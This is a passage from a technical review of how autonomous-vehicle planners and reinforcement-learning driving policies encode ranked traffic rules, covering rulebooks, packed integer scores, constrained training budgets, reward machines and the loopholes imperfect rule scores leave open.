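
*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* uses acceptable risk thresholds to reduce both problems. If some of the remaining policies are acceptable under a rule, the algorithm discards the rest and moves on to the next rule. It minimizes the risk only if none is acceptable. To search efficiently, it divides the range of control settings into boxes and evaluates the risk at the centre of each. A known limit on how fast the risk can change then bounds the risk throughout the box. For example, if the risk is 0.010 at the centre and can change by at most 0.005 within the box, every policy in the box is below a threshold of 0.02. The algorithm can stop at any time and bound how far its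 answer is from the best one.

A threshold prevents oversensitivity to small differences only among trajectories that satisfy it. With a threshold of 5, both trajectories in Halder and colleagues' pair satisfy the first rule, so the second rule determines the choice. With a threshold of 2, they exceed the threshold by 1.005 and 1.006, so the difference of 0.001 again determines the choice.

### Weights that change during the search

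Preemptive optimization can also get stuck. While it minimizes a higher rule it ignores the lower ones, so it may settle on a trajectory that leaves them no room to improve. Penlington and colleagues instead keep all the rules in one weighted sum and change the weights as the search proceeds. With five rules, the planner minimizes

r₀ + r₁/λ + r₂/λ² + r₃/λ³ + r₄/λ⁴

where r₀ is the score on the top rule and r₄ the score on the lowest. The value of λ starts near 1 and grows, so the lower rules help to guide the search at first and gradually lose influence. For any two trajectories, the sum agrees with the lexicographic order once λ is large enough.

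The result depends on how fast λ grows. In a test problem with two rules, Penlington and colleagues ran the search from 10,000 random starting points. When λ grew by 10% per step, only 2.5% of the searches reached the best solution, because the lower-priority rule lost its influence too early. When λ grew by 0.1 per step, 73.5% did, and when it grew even more slowly, all of them did. Their convergence proof covers only the highest-priority rule, and guarantees convergence only to a point where small changes bring no improvement.

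They also tested the method in simulations based on recorded traffic. In one scene, a traffic jam fills the ego vehicle's lane, and another car cuts in ahead and brakes. Arriving on time outranks lane keeping, so the vehicle should move into the free lane on the left. The preemptive planner stayed behind the jam in all 15 variants. The new planner changed lanes in 14 and did better under the priority order in 13. In the other two, it briefly exceeded the speed limit or ended up on the shoulder. These two failures involved higher-ranked rules than the 13 successes, and the preemptive planner did better on the three most important rules when averaged over all 15 variants. In 150 ordinary scenarios, the new planner had lower average violations of all five rules, although the two planners tied in 117 of the scenarios.

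The priorities in these tests were far from strict. λ grew only to about 2.2 over the planner's 480 steps per decision, so each rule weighed about 2.2 times as much as the next, and the collision rule about 22 times as much as lane keeping. For the sum to rank (3.005, 100) ahead of (3.006, 2), λ would have to exceed 98,000, which would take about 10⁴⁰ steps on this schedule. The planner avoids oversensitivity only because it still trades important rules against minor ones.

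### Barrier functions and relaxed rules

Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, treat every rule as a hard limit and relax the less important ones only when necessary. They enforce the limits with control barrier functions, which restrict how fast a rule's margin may shrink. If b is the margin, the simplest version requires

db/dt ≥ −α · b

With α at 0.5 per second, the vehicle may use up a 20-metre margin at no more than 10 metres per second, and a 2-metre margin at no more than 1 metre per second. The permitted rate falls to zero along with the margin, so a vehicle that starts with a positive margin and always respects the limit never breaks the rule. Braking changes a distance only through speed, so Xiao and colleagues use a more elaborate version that also restricts the margin's higher derivatives.

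At each time step, these limits are linear in the control inputs, and a standard solver usually finds the smoothest permitted control in less than 0.01 seconds. If no control satisfies all the limits, the planner relaxes groups of equally ranked rules. With three groups, it tries relaxing the lowest-ranked group, then the middle one, then both, and only then any combination that includes the top group. Three groups give 2³ = 8 combinations, including the one with nothing relaxed, and ten groups would give 1,024. The planner also adds a weighted penalty for each relaxed rule, so the choice among relaxed rules again depends on weights.

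One of Xiao and colleagues' scenarios resembles the blocked lane. A parked car is in the way, and the minimum speed is the lowest-ranked rule. When they relaxed only that rule, the planner stopped behind the parked car and satisfied all the others. Under their definition, only a trajectory that broke the minimum-speed rule less could be better. But they noted that stopping might not be desirable, so they also relaxed lane keeping and comfort, and the vehicle drove past. The algorithm had followed the ranking correctly, so the remedy would be to rank progress higher.

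The method also covers only rules that must hold at all times. It cannot directly express "eventually arrive", so it has to use a minimum speed as a proxy for progress.

### Counting broken rules

A single number is much easier to construct if each rule counts only as kept or broken. To calculate their error value, Chang and colleagues add 2ᵐ for each broken rule, where m is the number of rules ranked below it. In their example with four rules, the weights are 8 for collisions, 4 for the next rule, and 1 each for the two rules at the bottom. A drive that breaks the collision rule and one of the bottom rules scores 8 + 1 = 9. Breaking all three lower rules scores 6, which is less than the 8 for a collision alone.

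In *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, Veer, Leung and colleagues use the same idea to construct a reward for N strictly ranked rules:

R = Σ ( a^(N−i+1) · step(ρᵢ) + ρᵢ/N )

The sum runs over the rules, starting with i = 1 for the most important. Here ρᵢ is the trajectory's robustness for rule i, and step(ρᵢ) is 1 if the trajectory keeps the rule and 0 if it breaks it. The constant a must be greater than 2, and every ρᵢ must lie between −a/2 and a/2. The last term adds the average robustness, which separates trajectories that keep the same rules.

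With three rules and a at 2.01, keeping the rules earns 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01 points, from most to least important. A trajectory that keeps only the top rule leads one that keeps only the other two by 8.12 − 6.05 = 2.07 points. Average robustness can't overturn this lead, because it always lies between −1.005 and 1.005, so two trajectories' averages differ by at most 2.01. Veer and colleagues prove that, for any number of rules, a trajectory that keeps the more important rules always gets the higher reward.

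The step function has no useful slope, so Veer and colleagues replace it with a steep S-shaped curve for planning. This weakens the guarantee near the boundary between keeping and breaking a rule. Suppose one trajectory keeps the top rule by 0.01 but clearly breaks the second, while another breaks the top rule by 0.01 but clearly keeps the second. With the steepness used in their illustration, the first trajectory gains only about 1.2 points over the other on the top rule and loses about 4 on the second, so the planner would choose the trajectory that breaks the more important rule.

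The reward also has many local maxima, where a gradient-based solver can get stuck. To find a good starting point, the planner builds 6⁵ = 7,776 rough trajectories from six basic actions, such as braking while turning left. It picks the one with the highest reward and refines it in ten gradient steps. Checking every combination of kept and broken rules would take up to 2ᴺ optimizations for N rules, while this method needs two.

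Veer and colleagues tested the planner in six simulated scenarios without changing its settings, apart from adding a stop-sign rule at junctions. When a stationary car appeared too close to stop for, the vehicle moved into the next lane. When another car occupied that lane, the vehicle crossed a solid line and used the shoulder. Planning took about 0.1 seconds on average and at most 0.133 seconds, fast enough to replan seven to ten times a second. However, the planner received the other vehicles' future movements as input, and six scenarios are too few to show how it would perform in ordinary traffic.

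Counting only which rules are broken gives the wrong answer for the broken-down car. Trajectory b, which passes the car, and trajectory e, which waits, both break the progress rule, but b also leaves its lane. With weights of 4, 2 and 1 for collisions, progress and lane keeping, b scores 3 and e scores 2. The vehicle therefore waits, even though progress outranks lane keeping and b makes much more progress. Veer and colleagues' reward is also higher for e. An engineer could relax the progress rule so that b satisfies it, but b would then have the same error value as a and c, which never return to the lane.

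### Severity bands in one integer

Halder and colleagues preserve both severity and strict priority by dividing each rule's score into bands. Band 0 means the trajectory follows the rule, and higher bands mean more serious violations. They reason that driving 0.5 km/h over the limit is practically the same as 1 km/h over, while 10 km/h over is much worse.

Once every score is a whole number with a fixed maximum, the planner can write the scores side by side as the binary digits of one integer. In the example of the broken-down car, the collision score is 0 or 1, so it needs one binary digit, or bit. Progress has scores from 0 to 6 and needs three bits, and lane keeping has scores from 0 to 3 and needs two. The lane score takes up the last two bits, so each progress band is worth 2² = 4 points and a collision is worth 2⁵ = 32:

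s = 32 · collision + 4 · progress + lane

For trajectory e, this gives 4 · 5 = 20. The worst progress and lane scores add up to only 27, so they can't outweigh a collision. Halder and colleagues prove that the integer reproduces the lexicographic order of the bands for any number of rules. The table compares this integer with the result of swapping progress and lane keeping, and with the error value from powers of two. Lower values are better throughout.

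| Trajectory | Collision, progress and lane bands | Bits | Packed score | Packed score if lane keeping outranks progress | Error value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b: passes and returns | 0, 1, 1 | 0 001 01 | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| a: passes, does not return | 0, 1, 2 | 0 001 10 | 6 | 17 | 3 |
| c: gets furthest, does not return | 0, 1, 3 | 0 001 11 | 7 | 25 | 3 |
| e: waits | 0, 5, 0 | 0 101 00 | 20 | 5 | 2 |
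| d: collides | 1, 4, 0 | 1 100 00 | 48 | 36 | 6 |

Swapping the two rules only changes the positions of their bits, so nobody has to tune a weight.

Bands also fix the oversensitive comparison. If each band is one unit wide, 3.005 and 3.006 fall into the same band, so the second rule decides and (3.006, 2) wins. But the problem returns at band edges. Scores of 2.9995 and 3.0005 also differ by only 0.001 yet fall into different bands, so the higher-priority rule decides.

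Treating any two scores within a fixed tolerance as equal would avoid these edges, but unlike fixed bands, it can make preferences circular. With a tolerance of 0.01, (3.008, 2) beats (3.000, 3), and (3.016, 1) beats (3.008, 2), because each pair ties on the first rule. But (3.000, 3) beats (3.016, 1), because their first scores are more than 0.01 apart.

### When bands reverse a preference

Banding can reverse the order of two trajectories. Trajectory c gets slightly further past the broken-down car than a, so c ranks higher under the exact scores. In Halder and colleagues' example, both progress scores fall into the same band, between 5 and 7. The trajectories are then compared by lane score, and a ranks higher because it strays less from its lane. Most people would probably prefer this order, but a band that is too wide could also hide an important difference in progress.

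To measure the effect, Halder and colleagues used a system with one moving point and eight ranked rules, for which they could compute the exact best solution. In one example with five bands per rule, the banded solution broke the second rule more than necessary, which let it satisfy the third. Across 10,000 random problems, the average excess violation fell as the number of bands grew. More bands bring the result closer to the strict order but also bring back its oversensitivity.

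### Tests in traffic scenarios

Halder and colleagues ran a more realistic test, with 12 rules in 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios. The top two rules, on the vehicle's physical limits and on collisions, counted only as kept or broken, so they took one bit each. The other ten had 31 violation bands each and took five bits each, so the packed score needed 2 + 10 · 5 = 52 bits. Censi and colleagues expect a complete rulebook to need about 200 rules, which could bring the score to 1,000 bits. That is too long for ordinary computer integers, but software for longer ones is widely available.

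The packed score jumps too abruptly for a gradient-based solver, so the planner searches by sampling. It varies the steering and acceleration at random, simulates the resulting trajectories, and shifts its plan towards those with low scores. Over 20 rounds, it reduces the variation and cuts the number of samples per round from 1,000 to 100. It then selects the best trajectory found in any round.

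Because of the priorities, the planner averages almost exclusively over samples that are equally good on every rule except the lowest. In the first round, ignoring a correction for the size of the control inputs, a sample one band worse on the lowest rule gets 37% of the best sample's weight. A sample one band worse on the next rule up scores 32 points more and gets almost none.

Preemptive optimization with the same sampling solver took 4.9 seconds on average, compared with 0.38 seconds for the packed score, and found no feasible solution in 51.3% of the scenarios. When it did find one, the two methods' solutions were nearly identical in quality. The failures are due more to this combination than to preemptive optimization itself, because the solver enforced earlier results by discarding every sample that did not match them, and sometimes no samples remained. The packed score's speed advantage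 is more convincing, because it needs one search instead of twelve.

Even so, 0.38 seconds is too slow for the test, in which the vehicle follows each plan for 0.2 seconds before replanning. The planner also planned only three seconds ahead and assumed that other road users would keep a constant velocity.

Halder and colleagues also minimized the packed score with five other solvers, giving each about the same number of trajectories to evaluate. Their solver did at least as well as random search in 93.1% of scenarios and the strongest rival, Frenetix, in 74.2%, so Frenetix found a strictly better trajectory in about a quarter of them. The packed score represents the banded order exactly, but a solver with limited time may still miss the best trajectory.

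Halder and colleagues intend this planner only for situations where the usual methods fail. The vehicle first looks for a trajectory that satisfies every rule, then tries to repair one that doesn't. It minimizes the packed score only if both attempts fail. Because the resulting manoeuvre is an intentional rule violation, they recommend that a remote operator or an automatic checker approve it first. Without approval, the vehicle carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

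## Training driving policies on rule scores

The planner that minimizes Halder and colleagues' packed score is too slow to replan as often as it needs to. Reinforcement learning does most of the searching in advance, over many simulated drives called episodes. The trained policy can then choose an action almost immediately on the road. But the policy learns the rules only through the score, so a flaw in the score can affect everything it does.

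### A penalty or a budget

Ordinary training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t and E is the average over many episodes. The discount factor γ, usually slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The simplest way to include a traffic rule is to subtract a penalty from rₜ whenever the vehicle breaks it.

Li, Patel and Büskens (2024), in *Let Hybrid A\* Path Planner Obey Traffic Rules*, built a reward entirely from such penalties. Their agent decides when to change lanes, and a conventional planner works out the path. One linear temporal logic (LTL) rule requires the vehicle to keep to the rightmost lane unless traffic is dense, and the other requires a safe distance to the vehicle in front during a lane change. Breaking either rule subtracts one point from the reward per time step. The agent learned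 on a simple oval track with one slower car ahead. On a different map, it kept the first rule in more than 85% of time steps in every test. The researchers also ran it on model cars. However, the reward includes nothing for progress, so an agent that followed the slower car in the right lane for the whole test would get a perfect score of zero.

The alternative is to keep rule violations out of the reward and give them a budget. This turns the task into a constrained Markov decision process, in which training has to

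maximize E[ Σ γᵗ·rₜ ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ·cₜ ] ≤ d

where cₜ is the cost of rule-breaking at step t and d is the budget for a whole episode.

*Learning to Obey Traffic Rules using Constrained Policy Optimization* (Wang, Pillmayer and Althoff, 2022) trains a driving policy with three of the German motorway rules as constraints: safe distance (R_G1), no unnecessary hard braking (R_G2) and speed limits (R_G3). The cost is 1 at every step where the vehicle breaks at least one of these rules and 0 otherwise, and the budget is 7.5. A separate reward gives 50 points for reaching the goal, subtracts 20 for a collision or leaving the road, and subtracts 10 for running out of time. It also includes a small term for getting closer to the goal.

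### What an expected budget permits

The recordings used in these experiments have 25 steps per second, so without discounting, a budget of 7.5 allows an average of 0.3 seconds of rule-breaking per drive. A policy could reach this limit by breaking a rule for 0.3 seconds in every drive, or by breaking the rules for ten seconds in three drives out of 100 and following them in the rest. The budget doesn't distinguish between these two policies, and since the cost is only 0 or 1, it doesn't reflect how serious each breach is either.

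Discounting loosens the limit further. With a common discount factor of 0.99 per step, a breach ten seconds into the drive counts 8% as much as one at the start. A vehicle could obey every rule for 10.4 seconds, break a rule at every step for the rest of a 40-second drive, and have a discounted cost of 7.3.

Wang and colleagues tighten the budget by applying it to the conditional value at risk, the average cost over the worst share of drives. When this share is one half, the policy with three bad drives in a hundred no longer complies, because its undiscounted cost averages 15 over the worst 50 drives. To speed up the calculation, they assume that costs follow a normal distribution. The average over the worst half is then the mean plus 0.8 standard deviations, and the average over the worst 90% is the mean plus about 0.2 standard deviations. A policy with a mean cost of 5 and a standard deviation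 of 4 therefore averages 8.2 over the worst half, which breaks the budget, and 5.8 over the worst 90%, which does not.

To enforce the budget, the training program minimizes

(L_r + λ·L_c) / (1 + λ)

where L_r falls as the reward improves and L_c falls as violations become rarer. The multiplier λ is a weight on the rules, like the weights in a planner's cost function, but nobody has to choose it. It rises while the policy is over budget and falls when the policy is under it. Simple versions of this adjustment tend to overshoot in both directions, so Wang and colleagues use a feedback controller, similar to the one in a car's cruise control, to steady it. *A modern perspective on safe automated driving* (2022) uses the same separation of reward and cost for merging traffic, and likewise avoids having to tune the reward.

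An engineer may find a budget easier to justify than a weight, because "0.3 seconds per drive" describes behaviour. But someone still has to choose the number, since the law doesn't specify one. Wang and colleagues also tried a budget of zero, which is closest to what the law requires, but training did not converge.

Fixed weights still apply to anything left in the reward. Under Wang and colleagues' reward, if discounting and the small distance term are ignored, trying to reach the goal has a higher expected reward than waiting for time to run out unless the risk of a collision exceeds 86%.

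They tested the trained agents on recorded German motorway traffic and compared them with worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), an existing method for constrained training.

| Method | Share of drives that the limit covers | Collided | Left the road | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WCSAC | worst 50% | 4.0% | 45.9% | 47.3% |
| WCSAC | worst 90% | 2.4% | 11.3% | 81.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | worst 50% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 91.2% |
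| Wang and colleagues | worst 90% | 1.8% | 1.5% | 91.3% |

All four agents followed the three rules more often than the human drivers in the recordings. Human drivers are a weak baseline for the safe-distance rule, since Maierhofer and colleagues had found that more than a third of drivers broke it. The agents were also much more dangerous than people. A collision in 1.8% of drives, each lasting up to 40 seconds, amounts to at least one collision every 37 minutes of driving. The test setup may have caused some of these collisions, since the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and could not react to the agent.

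The WCSAC agents had slightly lower total costs in training than Wang and colleagues' agents, but their episodes ended sooner and their average cost per step was higher. A vehicle that has left the road can't break any more rules in that episode, so a budget per episode favours short drives. If the agent were instead rewarded for each compliant step, it could collect more reward by taking longer to arrive.

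### Rules that depend on the past

Reinforcement learning normally assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action, but many traffic rules also depend on what happened earlier. Under R_G1, a gap of 5 metres at motorway speed is legal two seconds after another car begins to cut in, but illegal four seconds after. If the positions and speeds are the same at both moments, an agent that observes only these cannot distinguish the two cases.

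An agent that cannot observe when a cut-in began learns an average penalty for short gaps. If two thirds of the short gaps in its training were violations, it will treat every short gap as two thirds of a violation and probably restore the distance sooner than it has to. If nearly all of them followed recent cut-ins, which the rule exempts, it will learn that tailgating carries little penalty. Wang and colleagues' version of R_G1 includes this exemption, but the observations they describe, such as distances, relative speeds, relative accelerations and speed limits, don't include when a cut-in began.

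At a stop sign, a car that has stopped at the line and is just starting to move can have the same position and speed as one that is rolling through. An agent without memory therefore cannot learn that only the first is allowed. If the penalty for rolling through is large, the agent may never leave the line.

Adding the missing history to the agent's observations solves this problem. For R_G1, a timer of the seconds since the last cut-in is enough. For a rule with an automaton, such as slowing down until a pedestrian reaches the pavement, the agent needs the automaton's current state. The training program already runs a monitor to calculate the reward, so it can pass this information to the agent with little extra computation. But the vehicle then has to run the same monitor on the road, because the policy depends on its output.

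A reward machine combines the memory and the reward. It has a set of states, events move it from one state to another, and each move has its own reward. The agent observes the machine's current state along with the road. *Traffic Rule Compliant AVs using end-to-end RL* applies a reward machine to stop lines, where the vehicle may pass only after it has stopped. Its controllers obeyed the rules in all tested scenarios and had no collisions.

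*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) uses signal temporal logic (STL) formulas as the events in reward machines. Several machines can run in parallel, and the total reward is a weighted sum of their rewards. A formula may refer to future steps, so the monitor calculates an interval that must contain the final robustness. Suppose a rule requires the car to stay in its lane for ten steps, and its smallest margin over the first four is 0.5 metres. The final robustness can't exceed 0.5, but it could still become negative. Long formulas remain undecided for most of an episode, so Gómez Ruiz and colleagues use short ones as events and long ones only to grade complete episodes.

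They first tested the method in a small grid world, where an agent has to pick up a key and then open a door. On the largest grid, agents with the reward machine took 27 steps on average, while agents without it took 926 and usually failed. On one of the smaller grids, the reward machine made no real difference. Reward machines can also reward intermediate steps such as picking up the key, so the gain may not come from memory alone.

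In their motorway simulation, one formula detects when the ego vehicle has been too close to a car ahead "for too long", meaning for ten steps in a row. Others detect whether it is driving fast and whether it has stayed out of the right lane. The machine lets an engineer withhold the reward for speed while another car is dangerously close. Changing the penalty for staying out of the right lane changed how often the agent settled there, as intended. The test did not compare agents with and without the machine.

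### Turning robustness into a reward at every step

A formula's robustness at the end of an episode can serve as the reward, but one number after thousands of actions gives the training algorithm little information about which actions helped. Calculating robustness over a short sliding window provides more frequent feedback, though the standard measure still reflects only the worst-satisfied requirement.

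In *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021) score each requirement separately at every step. They divide the requirements into three classes: safety, such as not hitting a wall; a single target, such as completing a lap; and comfort, such as steering smoothly. Safety ranks first, then the target, then comfort. A safety requirement scores 1 if the state satisfies it and 0 otherwise. The other scores range from 0 for the worst possible violation to 1 for full satisfaction.

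They combine the scores r into a potential for each state s:

Ψ(s) = Σ r(φ, s) · Π r(φ′, s)

The sum runs over all requirements φ, and the product runs over the requirements φ′ that outrank φ. With one requirement in each class, the potential is S + S·T + S·T·C, where S, T and C are the safety, target and comfort scores. If a car is halfway round the track and has a comfort score of 0.8, the potential is 1 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.9. If the car hits a wall, S becomes 0, and so does the potential.

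This gives priority to the higher classes, but not strictly. A car halfway round with perfect comfort has a potential of 2.0, which is higher than the 1.9 of a car 60% of the way round with a comfort score of 0.5. Comfort also counts for more as the lap goes on, because its score is multiplied by progress.

At each step, the agent receives the change in potential on top of a basic reward R for reaching the target:

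R′ = R + Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s)

where s′ is the next state. Over an undiscounted episode, the changes add up to the final potential minus the initial one, since everything in between cancels. Berducci and colleagues use this cancellation to show that the extra reward does not change which policy is best. In their experiments, agents trained with it also learned faster than those trained with most other rewards.

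The same cancellation means that a smooth drive and a jerky one that start and end in the same states get the same total. But in practice, the comfort requirements raised the share of time with smooth control from 32% to 70%, and the share below the maximum speed from 36% to 99%. This is probably because training used a discount factor of 0.99, so the terms did not cancel exactly and about 1% of the potential at each moment remained in the total. The comfort requirements may therefore have worked because the training did not meet the condition for the guarantee.

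Berducci and colleagues compared their reward with four other kinds of reward on two driving tasks. The first percentage in each cell is the share of test episodes that were safe, and the second is the share that were safe and also reached the target.

| Reward | Complete a lap | Follow another car |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical potential | 97% / 73% | 100% / 99% |
| Written by hand | 74% / 74% | 97% / 97% |
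| Weighted sum, safety weighted most | 96% / 75% | 82% / 81% |
| Robustness of the whole episode | 38% / 32% | 94% / 12% |
| Robustness over a sliding window | 0% / 0% | 31% / 0% |

Both robustness rewards did badly, which is strong evidence against using one formula for a task with many requirements. The evidence against weighted sums depends on the task. The weighted sum did as well as the hierarchical potential on the lap task but clearly worse when following another car. It did much worse with a simulated walking robot, which reached its target safely in 43% of episodes with the weighted sum and 96% with the hierarchical potential. On rough ground, the rates were 3% and 85%.

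The policies also worked on physical model race cars. Berducci and colleagues had varied the car's mass, sensor noise and motor response in simulation so that the policy would not depend on exact values. In filmed demonstrations, one car drove smoothly round a track and another followed a leader at a comfortable distance. The researchers do not give success rates for the physical cars.

This scheme has no separate class for traffic law. In the lap task, the maximum speed is a comfort requirement, so it ranks below finishing the lap. Berducci and colleagues leave legal and ethical requirements to future work.

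### A learned cost for a planner

Training can also improve a planner instead of replacing it. Many reinforcement-learning systems combine an actor, which chooses actions, with a critic, which estimates the total future reward from a given state. In 2025, researchers replaced the actor with a motion planner that used the critic's output as its cost. To train the critic, they used the robustness of three German motorway rules, arranged in a rulebook, as the reward.

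This design combines some strengths of both approaches. The planner still generates trajectories that engineers can inspect, and the critic estimates what will happen after the planned trajectory ends, which an ordinary rule score for that trajectory can't include. For example, a lane change might be legal now but leave the vehicle beside a slow lorry when a no-overtaking zone begins. The rule score for the next few seconds would be perfect, but a good critic would give the manoeuvre a high cost.

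The researchers used 100 scenarios from highD, the same drone recordings that Maierhofer and colleagues had monitored. The learned value responded to a no-overtaking sign from about 70 metres away instead of 50. At 30 metres per second, the extra 20 metres give the planner another 0.7 seconds. But the evidence consists largely of heatmaps of the critic's learned value, which show it changing ahead of the sign but not how many violations the planner avoids as a result.

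The critic must also handle a changing number of vehicles, since a rule such as R_G1 applies to every vehicle in range. A graph with vehicles as nodes handles this better than a fixed list of inputs. Peiss, Wohlgemuth and colleagues used such graphs to train an agent on a series of driving tasks that incorporate traffic rules.

Unlike a formula, a learned cost comes from a neural network, the critic, which will be wrong about some states. Because the planner selects the trajectory with the lowest cost, it will tend to select trajectories whose cost the critic underestimates.

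### Tuning a driving model on the Highway Code

Dagda and colleagues trained the largest model in this line of work, a vision-language-action model with two billion parameters. It takes a camera image, the vehicle's state and a navigation instruction, and outputs throttle and steering values and a written explanation. They first trained the model to copy an automated expert driver, using about 20,000 images from CARLA, a driving simulator. They then refined it with reinforcement learning, using three checks based on the British Highway Code that cover safe speed, following distance and priority for vulnerable road users.

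For each image, the training program does the following:

1. It samples four candidate actions close to the model's current choice.
2. It uses a simple model of vehicle motion to predict where each action would take the car a short time later.
3. A separate vision-language model answers questions about the image, such as whether a pedestrian intends to cross, and a reasoning program uses the answers to determine which checks apply.
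4. Each check that applies gives the candidate +1 for passing or −1 for failing.
5. The program adjusts the driving model towards candidates that score better than the average of the four.

For n checks that apply, of which the candidate passes k, the reward is

R = (sum of the check scores)/n + 0.05·k/n − ‖a − a\*‖²

The last term is the squared difference between the candidate action a and the expert's action a\*. Passing a check instead of failing it raises the score by 2.05/n points, where n is the number of checks that apply. Closing the throttle when the expert keeps it fully open lowers the score by one point. If only one check applies, closing the throttle to pass it still raises the score overall. If three apply and closing the throttle fixes only one of them, the gain is 0.68 points, so the model scores higher by copying the expert and breaking the rule.

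The formula also weights all the checks equally, so failing to slow for a child at a crossing counts the same as following slightly too closely. Each check scores only +1 or −1, so when all four candidates fail a check, it doesn't help rank them. A graded score such as robustness would still rank the candidate that came closest to passing above the others.

The table shows how often the model passed each check when that check applied, across about 3,600 test images. The model was trained with the best of three methods.

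| Check | After copying the expert | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Safe speed | 96% | 100% |
| Following distance | 87% | 90% |
| Priority for vulnerable road users | 0% | 100% |
| Overall pass rate | 92.9% | 97.6% |

With the first training method, the model passed 92.9% of the checks overall, even though it never slowed down as required when it had to give way, which is a dangerous fault. The other two methods reached 97.3% and 97.4%, so the choice of method made little difference to the overall rate.

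The expert did not always satisfy the checks, so copying it was a problem. On icy roads, the imitating model passed the speed check only 43.6% of the time, and reinforcement learning raised this to 100%. Rule scores can therefore be useful even when there are plenty of demonstrations to copy. But the motion model does not include tyre slip, so the test does not show that a real car would slow down in time on ice.

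### What the 97.6% measures

The checks use first-order logic, not temporal logic, and apply to a prediction over a short time. They can't express a requirement such as "wait until the pedestrian has crossed". The priority check tests only whether the car begins to slow down. A car that eased off the throttle and then drove through the crossing in front of a pedestrian could pass this check in the first image, and the score of 100% does not rule this out.

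Dagda and colleagues also trained versions of the model with one check removed from the reward. Removing the priority check raised violations of the priority rule from 0% to 6.1%. Removing only the speed check raised violations of the priority rule to 5.4%, although the priority check was still in the reward. Dagda and colleagues conclude that the model learns each behaviour mainly from the check that covers it, but the result for the speed check suggests that the model also learns a general habit of slowing down from the checks.

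The model's driving is consistent with this. On straight roads, the best version braked in 38.7% of its decisions and accelerated in 4%, compared with about 30% and 10% for versions trained with the other two methods. Slowing down helps with all three checks, and none of them penalizes driving too slowly. Only the term for copying the expert counteracts this. That term may also explain part of the improvement, since the imitating model was still far from the expert's throttle values when reinforcement learning began. A version trained with that term alone would separate the two effects, but every version in the comparison kept at least two of the three checks.

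Training and testing used the same checks, so any mistake in the checks affects both. Suppose the vision-language model misses one pedestrian in ten. The driving model gets no penalty in training for failing to slow for those pedestrians, and the program records no violation in the test. The reported violation rate could be 0% while the car failed to slow for up to 10% of the pedestrians it should give way to. The test shows that the model learned the checks and applies them to new images, but not how well the checks represent the Highway Code.

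A separate test could take every pedestrian's position from the simulator instead of using the vision-language model's answers. The test should also let the model drive. Dagda and colleagues tested predictions on recorded images, so an action never changed the model's next input, and they list driving in the simulator as future work. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes the ability to optimize long-term results through interaction as the key advantage of reinforcement learning. Training on one short prediction at a time gives up most of that advantage.

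### Optimizing against an imperfect score

A planner also minimizes an imperfect score, but training involves a much larger search. Berducci and colleagues trained each driving policy for a million steps. If the score differs from the law somewhere, a search of that size has a good chance of finding behaviour that exploits the difference, and the policy will then repeat that behaviour whenever it improves the score.

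Standard robustness can give a car a better score for following dangerously closely. This happens with the safe-distance rule when its exception for cut-ins is left out. In this case, the score also stays constant for gaps between about 2.8 and 8.3 metres, so a policy that starts out tailgating at 6 metres would get no signal to drop back.

Other loopholes come from how a formula measures time. The motorway formula used by Gómez Ruiz and colleagues detects a car only when it is too close for ten steps in a row, so it misses an agent that drops back for one step in every ten. Counting the total time spent too close would remove this loophole, but the agent would then need to observe the running total.

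Gómez Ruiz and colleagues found a similar loophole in another experiment, in which a cart balancing a pole had to visit one region and then move to a second. The cart earned two points per step after reaching the first region and ten per step in the second. Some agents never left the first part of the track, because the smaller reward was steady and moving on risked dropping the pole. The researchers added a formula that ended the episode if the cart stayed in that part for 300 steps. All ten training runs then learned the full task, with total rewards of about 3,000, compared with about 800 for the agents that had been stuck. However, the researchers had to notice the behaviour before they could write a formula to prevent it.

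*Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Lane and colleagues, 2024) uses rule scores to tune an object detector. The detector's "action" is the set of objects it reports, which a conventional controller uses to drive a simulated car. The reward depends on violations of four rules, which cover collisions, clearance, unnecessary braking and progress. It uses a rulebook's violation scores but not its priorities. Tuning the detector this way has a clear advantage over ordinary training, which treats all detection errors alike even though missing a pedestrian ahead matters far more than missing a parked car on a side street. In simulation, the tuned detectors led to safer driving than the originals.

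Fan and colleagues assume that the controller would break no rules if it had perfect information. If that assumption is false, training could reward detection errors. For example, if the controller tends to brake too late, a detector could reduce collisions by placing cars closer than they are. This would improve the rule score, but another controller using the same detector would brake too early.

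Formal rules have an advantage over a learned reward because an engineer can read the formula and work out where it fails, as with the flat stretch between 8.3 and 2.8 metres. But engineers can't detect such a failure from a high score on the same formula that trained the policy. A useful test would grade the policy with a rule set someone else wrote, count how often each rule applied, and record how far the vehicle travelled. A policy that had only learned to slow down would score well on many of the rules but not travel far.

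## Trading rule violations against progress

A cost that counts only rule violations is lowest, or close to it, when the car stays parked. A parked car obeys almost every traffic rule, since it can't speed, tailgate or cross a solid line. Of the 19 objectives in the benchmark by Chang and colleagues, it would normally fail only the one about reaching its destination. To make the car drive, an engineer has to give progress some value too, and that value affects which rules the car will break and for how long.

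### A rule, a reward or a rank

One solution is to include the law's ban on driving too slowly. The German motorway rule on impeding traffic, R_G4, sets a minimum speed 54 km/h below the highest permitted speed, but it does not reward driving faster than that minimum. On a motorway without a speed limit, where Maierhofer and colleagues assume a suggested speed of 132 km/h, a car doing 80 km/h complies with the rule.

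The rule also makes an exception for a slow vehicle ahead, so a car can wait behind a broken-down vehicle indefinitely without counting as impeding traffic. The traffic-flow rule in Halder and colleagues' 12-rule tests has the same exception. In *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025) give the duty to keep up with traffic as an example of a context-dependent rule that a yes-or-no test captures poorly.

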